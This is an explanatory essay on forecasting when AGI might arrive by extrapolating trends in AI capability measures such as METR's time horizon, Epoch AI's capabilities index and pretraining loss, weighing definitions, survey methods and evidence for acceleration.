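# Using straight-line trends in AI progress to set probabilities for AGI by 2026 and 2050

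## The argument from a straight line, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Trend extrapolation, one of the main ways of forecasting when AGI will arrive, fits a line to past measurements of what AI systems could do and extends it to predict later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that start from the supply of computing power. According to the review, trend extrapolation uses observable data and has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields such as computer chips, but its main weakness is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

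### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a short version of the argument in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for a date. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said AI systems were starting to reach PhD level, after being at undergraduate level a year earlier and high school level the year before that. If you "just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", he said, you would think AGI arrives by 2026 or 2027.

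He called this "totally unscientific" and correctly predicted that people would repeat the dates without the caveats. Those caveats included the risk that developers could run out of data, fail to build large enough clusters of chips, or lose their supply of chips to a conflict over Taiwan. "I don't fully believe the straight line extrapolation," he said. He thought a mild delay was most likely, but didn't rule out AGI taking more than a hundred years.

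Amodei restated the argument in January 2026, again with a condition. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would surpass people at nearly every task within a few years at most if the exponential progress of the past decade continued, which he called "not certain". The full essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), says such AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further away. The near end of his range had therefore moved from 2026 to 2027.

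The 2024 remark needs five premises to reach its conclusion:

- **A measure.** Amodei's is the level of schooling that a system's answers resemble.
- **A line.** Past values have to form a regular pattern, here about one level a year.
- **A threshold.** Some point on the measure has to count as AGI. For Amodei it lies beyond the PhD, above the best human professionals.
- **A link between the measure and AGI.** A system that reaches the threshold must really have the abilities that AGI requires, and not only the ones the measure picks up. Amodei conceded that one could quibble about which tasks he had in mind.
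- **A continuing trend.** The line must hold until it reaches the threshold. Nearly all of his caveats concern this premise.

The measure looks like the weakest part of the argument. Levels of schooling have an order but no units. Nothing shows that the step from undergraduate to PhD is as large as the step from high school to undergraduate, so the line is straight only because Amodei spaced the levels evenly. Earlier in the interview, he also cited scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks. The best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months, and he guessed that it would reach 90% in another year. But the score can't exceed 100%, and at a constant pace it would do so in under eleven months. Amodei said later in the interview that progress on the test would soon slow for this reason. A long extrapolation needs a measure with units and plenty of room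 to rise. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated chance of success.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Suppose that every six months researchers measure the longest task an AI system can complete, and they get 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The table compares this series (A) with a second invented series (B) that grows faster.

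| Month | A: hours | A: doublings so far | B: hours | B: doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 6 |

Series A gains one hour, then two, then four, so it curves upward on an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 4 to 8, and series A becomes a straight line. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is a constant six months.

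If the measure now stands at *h*, the threshold is *H* and the doubling time is *D*, such a line reaches the threshold after *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*), which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. Going from 8 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or 26 months for series A. A threshold twice as high would add only six months, while a doubling time twice as long would double the whole wait. The predicted date is therefore much less sensitive to modest errors in the threshold than to errors in the slope.

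People use "accelerating" to mean quite different things. Series A accelerates in raw units, gaining one hour in the first six months and four in the last six. A constant doubling time produces this pattern on an ordinary scale, and the straight line already includes it. Someone who moves the forecast earlier because the curve steepens is counting the same growth twice.

In series B the doubling time shrinks from six months to three and then to two, so the line steepens even on a logarithmic scale. This steepening is what acceleration means in a forecast of this kind, and it brings the date forward. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, puts the doubling time for the time horizon at seven months before 2024 and four months since. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching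 tasks that take a working month would require another 5.8 doublings, which would take about 23 months at the newer pace, giving a date in 2028, or 41 months at the older pace, giving early 2030.

Neither slope is enough to tell how soon AI will reach a particular goal, because that also depends on how far away the goal is. Steve Newman made this point in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, in reply to Amodei's remark. He compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, fast but still far from the other shore, while others pictured a speedboat on a lake or a tired rower. A graph of software tasks can steepen while another ability that AGI requires improves slowly or goes unmeasured.

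### What counts as AGI

How far AI is from AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and people define it very differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as a sign of AGI.

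Some definitions cover only work done through a computer. Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body, but it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use everything a remote worker uses, and carries out tasks of days or weeks on its own. According to Amodei, its developers can also run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, so his definition covers the supply of chips as well as ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more exact test for its expert panel. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post instead describes the target as beating the best human performance on the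 vast majority of such tasks. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which Sarma and colleagues quote, requires "most economically valuable work" but does not specify what "most" covers.

Other definitions cover every kind of job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, used two. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service.

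The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. These sound like nearly the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and could not explain it. Respondents may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The questions leading up to the one on occupations may also have swayed them. These asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked for a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The change of wording hardly alters the logical content, yet it moved the date by 69 years, far more than any dispute about the slope of a line does.

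Forecasters also differ in which stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

For these reasons, a forecaster has to define AGI before drawing the line. The definition determines which measurements are relevant. If AGI includes the work of electricians and surgeons, even a steep graph of software tasks cannot show when it will arrive. Defining AGI first also removes the temptation to choose whichever meaning the line reaches at a convenient date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the leading AI companies each circulate working definitions that suit their own roadmaps.

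### A date, a median and a probability

The date when a line crosses a threshold is the date AGI arrives if every premise holds. Even with a fixed definition of AGI, that date is not yet a forecast, because it has no probability attached. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, after allowing for the ways the premises could fail. Amodei's line, for example, reached AGI in 2026 or 2027, but he thought a delay was most likely, so his median was presumably later than the date he is known for.

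A probability by a date turns the question round: the forecaster fixes the year and estimates the chance. This is the most useful form for someone with a plan to make, and a median does not supply it unless the rest of the distribution comes too. The Forecasting Research Institute panel, which answered in April and May 2026, is a good example of how much can go missing. The headline is a median forecast of 2050. But the institute had asked for two things: the probability that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the likely year *if* that happens. The median expert gave 80% for the first. The year 2050 answers only the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying through gives about 40% by 2050, 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the date with an even chance overall slips to the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers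 need not multiply exactly.)

The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the answers given as years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those given as probabilities after 34. The researchers did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 figure.

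The headline figure also depends on the pooling method, which was to fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the tasks and occupations questions from the same survey and uses the median expert instead of the average. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline figure implies a chance of a little over one half by 2048.

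Turning a line into a probability takes the following steps, in this order:

1. Define AGI, including whether physical work counts and whether the forecast concerns existence or deployment.
2. Choose a measure with units and room to grow.
3. Fit the line on a suitable scale, and test whether it has steepened.
4. Decide what value of the measure would count as AGI under the definition from step 1.
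5. Check whether the abilities that are improving include the ones AGI still lacks.
6. Judge how long the trend can last.
7. Convert the crossing date into a probability by a stated year, with an allowance for error in each of the earlier steps.

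## Choosing what to measure

Amodei's ladder of schooling had an order but no units. Most forecasters now use one of three numbers: how long a task an AI system can complete, how well it does across many tests, or how accurately it predicts text. A few use financial measures. The meaning of a straight-line trend depends on how people built the measure.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes about nine minutes,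 and writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Human times vary by multiples, and the geometric mean stops one slow person from dominating. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. On the research problems, each person had about eight hours, and the group's average score became the pass mark for AI systems.

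Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. It worked through a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each system's record:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of *h* and α that best match the system's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the length of task that the system completes half the time, which is its 50% time horizon. The parameter α sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

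Suppose *h* is two hours and α is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The curve gives a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% at 24 minutes, so the system's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The longest 50% horizon in the paper was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. The 50% horizon for GPT-2, from 2019, was two seconds.

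The horizon measures how much human labour an AI system can replace at that success rate, as Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained in a January note (METR, 2026). People often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes much faster.

The main attraction of measuring tasks by how long they take humans is that, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), this allows comparisons between very different kinds of task. The paper adds that the clear trend suggests the measure has captured something real. The measure also covers a wide enough range to compare GPT-2 with o3, whereas on an ordinary benchmark, depending on its difficulty, either GPT-2 would score zero or o3 would get full marks.

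### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built its index, the ECI, to combine benchmarks. There are dozens of them, few models have taken them all, and each stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The index explains every result with one equation:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The score is the share of a benchmark's marks that a model earns. *C* is the model's capability, which is the same on every benchmark. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Both are the same for every model. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Psychologists use this approach, called item response theory, to compare people who sat different exams.

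On an invented benchmark with *D* = 150 and α = 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 scores 27%, one at 150 scores 50%, and one at 155 scores 73%. A model at 170 scores 98%, which leaves little room for stronger models to score differently. Harder benchmarks are then used to compare them, and models tested on both the old and new benchmarks make it possible to put all the results on a single scale. Missing results do little harm if enough models and benchmarks overlap.

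The equation doesn't fix the scale, however, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers also can't tell from an ECI of 160 what a model can do, whereas they can at least picture a kind of job from a horizon of five hours.

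### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, especially reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. It is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in a text the model was not trained on, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

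GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. That increase seems small for such a change in ability, so judging progress by the size of the numbers can be misleading.

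Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent, and that most other AI methods harness the intelligence produced by training on text prediction. Loss is also a practical measure because it needs no human timing or pass mark and registers small improvements. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the published series as 13 models tested on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code, so the test text has stayed the same since GPT-3.5.

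Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections concern Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three:

- Loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds.
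- A developer can shift the number by changing the training recipe or the format of the evaluation.
- A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The second would matter most if companies had a reason to manipulate the figure, and the third is about policy. The first is a problem for any forecaster. On Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss can even rank two models in the wrong order: GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scores 137 to o3's 149.

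Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress is missed by looking only at loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, the ECI at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the improvement would therefore not show up on a graph of loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, but Kaplan's examples suggest that loss also misses a lot of their progress.

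### Units of equal size

Ideally, equal distances on the graph would represent equal gains in capability, as equal distances on a thermometer represent equal differences in temperature. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI has this property. There is no independent measurement of capability to check the units against, so a measure can rank models correctly without reliably showing how far apart they are.

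Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks apart in the winter of 2025–26. METR put their 50% horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this upgrade of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is very hard to believe. The upgrade is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives the two models 149.97 and 154.98, a rise of five points, which is a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

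The equations have the same form, with log *h* in the place of *C* and log *t* in the place of *D*, so the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon. If *C* rises by the same amount every year, *h* multiplies by the same factor every year. This is why the ECI graph looks linear while the time horizon graph looks exponential. Both can describe the same progress in the same models, so it makes no sense to cite one as evidence against the other.

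There is no good reason to think that equal steps on either measure are equal steps in capability. The ECI counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as much as a rise from 50% to 73% because it assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. People also design new benchmarks around tasks that current models do badly on, so the measure changes as the models improve.

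Another problem with time horizon is that its exponential growth might come from how human completion times rise with difficulty. A fluent reader of Russian may translate a page in ten minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary needs two days, but few would call the fluent reader a hundred times more capable. If human times multiply by the same factor with each equal step in difficulty, the time horizon of an AI that improves steadily will grow exponentially. Loss has exact mathematical units, but there is no evidence that each reduction of a hundredth of a point adds the same amount of ability.

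One reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be about twice as useful, whatever that implies about its intelligence. This is a good reply for economic forecasts, with some qualifications. In METR's January note, Kwa warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in ways that take longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Kwa also could not explain why, when OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, their success did not correlate with the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes.

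Forecasters who want to measure what people will pay for could plot the revenue of AI companies. Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, and customers judge usefulness with their own money. But revenue also depends on prices, competition, the supply of chips and how quickly firms change their habits. A company that halves its price and sells twice as much work shows no revenue growth. Revenue could also rise for years while firms adopted a model that had stopped improving. Revenue therefore suits forecasts of when AI will have large economic effects much better than forecasts of when a capability will first exist.

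Extrapolation can still be useful despite the problem of units. A line through log *h* could correctly predict when a system will first reach a 167-hour horizon, even if nobody knew how much more capable that system would be. But the shape of the curve cannot support the claim that AI is becoming twice as capable every few months.

### Is a tenfold step always the same step?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from how the systems performed on it. They then related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of METR's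 straight line.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a two-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to straight. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

The new model also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Estimates for these systems changed a good deal, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, however, the gain in accuracy was within the margin of error.

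Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's underlying ability, rescaled to fit the same graph, the points almost coincided with METR's. Ability depends on a system's results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is only a small part of the suite. Neither fit uses release dates, so the exponential growth does not come from the assumptions behind either one. METR's line may track ability more accurately than it tracks task length in minutes.

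This matters more for forecasts than for measuring past progress. METR's longest tasks are about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones must follow the same pattern. If a month-long task is barely harder for AI than a week-long one, horizons will grow quickly through that range with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons will stall even as ability keeps improving. Anyone extending the line to a working month is assuming that neither will happen.

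### Are the human times good enough?

A harsher critique, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* in the newsletter Transformer, argues that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions, partly because of the tasks behind it. They are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and never involve other people or AI agents. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Models may also have seen some of the answers. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks lasting a minute or more in METR's main collection, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions.

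Most of the critique is about the people METR timed. Each task had only about three successful attempts, by engineers recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so working slowly could earn them more. Many lacked the relevant expertise. On a handful of problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Witkin added that METR's error bars on the trend leave out any uncertainty about the human times.

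METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but its paper and Kwa's January note address many of these points. Models did worse on messy tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set. On the code problems, which no model could have seen in training, success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict. This partly addresses the worry about leaked solutions, though it rests on very few problems. Kwa and colleagues thought that their pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. Because they counted only successful attempts, they suspected that their figures for long tasks were too low, whereas Witkin concluded that they were too high.

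Kwa accepts that any one model's horizon is imprecise. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa defends the slope instead. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the line would shift but its slope would stay the same. Random errors in the times also made little difference when the researchers simulated them.

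Witkin's best argument is that the errors may not be uniform. Specialists might save little time on short tasks and a great deal on long ones, which would make the true line shallower. Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even this kind of error would not change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports him. If the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of five on the longest, it removes 2.3 of the 13.3 doublings in the range, and a doubling time of seven months becomes about eight and a half.

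The reply is much weaker for recent models. If the fivefold error built up entirely between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, it would cancel most of the three doublings there. Kwa himself relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The human times are good enough to show that horizons have grown enormously since 2019, but they are much weaker support for a forecast that relies on the last year or two of the graph.

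### Four tests for a measure

**Range.** A measure needs enough tasks at the level of today's best systems, and ideally at the threshold too. The number of tasks matters as much as the length of the longest. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. A working month is more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite, so a forecast that reaches one extrapolates beyond the range of the tasks as well as into the future. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to add tasks without timing anyone, by estimating their difficulty from models' results and converting it into human time. The conversion is only as good as the link between time and difficulty, though, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this link is not a straight line.

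**Saturation.** A measure is saturating when its newest points become unusually sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that this was happening to the time horizon. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Forecasters can check for saturation by refitting the data under other reasonable assumptions, or without the hardest tasks, and seeing which points move. Adding harder benchmarks to the ECI can delay its saturation, as long as someone keeps making them. Loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows exactly how low that floor is.

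**Comparability over time.** Old and new models should be scored on the same test. Loss works well for this within one company but poorly between companies, because each uses its own code. The ECI changes as Epoch AI adds results and revises the scale. In an early version, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, while on the present scale they have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Even without a change of scale, one Epoch AI table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and another lists it at 153.06. A forecaster should take the whole series from a single edition rather than add new scores to an old download.

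Revenue is the measure closest to real work, because somebody has paid for the result, and loss is the furthest from it. The time horizon and the ECI fall in between, and both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

No candidate measure passes all four tests. The time horizon is the easiest to connect to a definition of AGI, but its most recent values are the least reliable. The ECI draws on more benchmarks and is a useful check on the time horizon. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears, because both tend to use tasks that can be scored automatically and could be wrong in the same direction. If they give different dates, the gap is a reasonable first estimate of how much uncertainty comes from the choice of measure.

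## Fitting the line and testing for acceleration

METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in years. The hard part is deciding which models and tasks to include and whether a single straight line is the right shape.

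### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR used its original 170 tasks to estimate that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that series later covered models released up to November 2025. The pace over the whole period was almost the same, with a doubling time of 196 days (confidence interval 162 to 223).

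METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR rescored 14 models, none older than GPT-4, and reused the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to draw a line back to 2019.

| Models on the line | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
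|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, partly from old scores |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considered them an improvement overall.

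Moving the start date matters even more. On the revised tasks, a line fitted from 2024 gives a doubling time less than half as long as one fitted from 2019. The 4.4 doublings from 8 hours to a working month would take 28 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

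The November estimate of 3.6 months, down from seven, is good evidence that progress has been faster than the long-run average. But the drop doesn't show that the pace doubled between early 2025 and late 2026, or that it increased further during 2026. January's estimates for recent models were already 131 and 89 days, and the November figure lies between them.

The difference between the two rates is still large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, compares roughly threefold yearly growth before 2024 with about tenfold yearly growth since. According to the post, METR had suspected a speed-up in its original paper, based on evidence from only six models.

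### Testing whether the line has bent

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a fairer test by comparing how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit.

The study used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
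- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the revised tasks
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine learning code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
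|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two joined at a date | Constant pace, or one change |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steadily rising pace |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rising pace |
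| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at date *t*₀ |

For the time horizon, *y* is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The researchers fitted each curve to the time horizons of models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict those of later models. They then added the next model, refitted and predicted again, and so on to the end of the data. Their main score was the typical size of the error over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance. The broad conclusions were the same when they repeated the exercise with only record-setting models, with all the main releases from three companies, and with two versions of the data that had a value for every day.

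Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split was the best predictor across these three measures, but the single line predicted best on WeirdML.

### Why two lines fitted best

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and developers train it to do this with a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

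The ECI scores show why it helps to separate reasoning models from non-reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, on April 14, 2025, and o3, a reasoning model, two days later. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.1 at 137 and o3 at 147, but a curve based only on release date must predict nearly the same score for both. Separating the two types also allows for a sudden jump, which a smooth curve has to spread over months.

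A jump may also explain why the best ECI scores seem to have sped up before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that these scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. If the scores jumped but the two fitted lines have to meet, the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher scores. The best scores now rise about 14 points a year, about twice as fast as before, so a jump of roughly three points would make the break appear five months early. The estimated date of a break is therefore poor evidence about its cause.

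The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Developers began to use more computing power on each answer and to do more reinforcement learning around the same time, so the split can't separate the effects of these changes.

The data also do not determine the exact shape of the acceleration. Epoch AI checked its rankings by rerunning them with one observation removed at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns stayed in the set of best performers. For each individual measure, several curves that bend upward did well.

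An invented example shows how this can happen. The table gives the number of doublings since year 0 under three curves that agree exactly in years 0, 2 and 3.

| Year | Two joined lines | Quadratic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 | 17.5 |

During the first three years, the curves differ by at most about a third of a doubling. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon is often a whole doubling in either direction, so a dozen noisy points aren't enough to tell the curves apart. Two years later, the hyperbolic curve is 4.5 doublings above the joined lines, or more than 20 times as high, and it becomes infinite in year 9. A forecaster therefore needs some reason besides the fit to expect one shape over another.

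### The recent fall in pretraining loss

A much larger change of slope appears in the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

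The finding is striking partly because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. But the data cover only one company, and the steep part of the trend is based on less than a year of releases. Cotra and Denain left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. They also discussed several ways to interpret the break and what further data would help.

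The main puzzle is that other measures don't have a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 note in which METR returned to this. OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not depart from theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Test scores depend on how much a model gains from writing a longer answer, and loss does not measure this. METR warned that such notes receive less review than its usual research.

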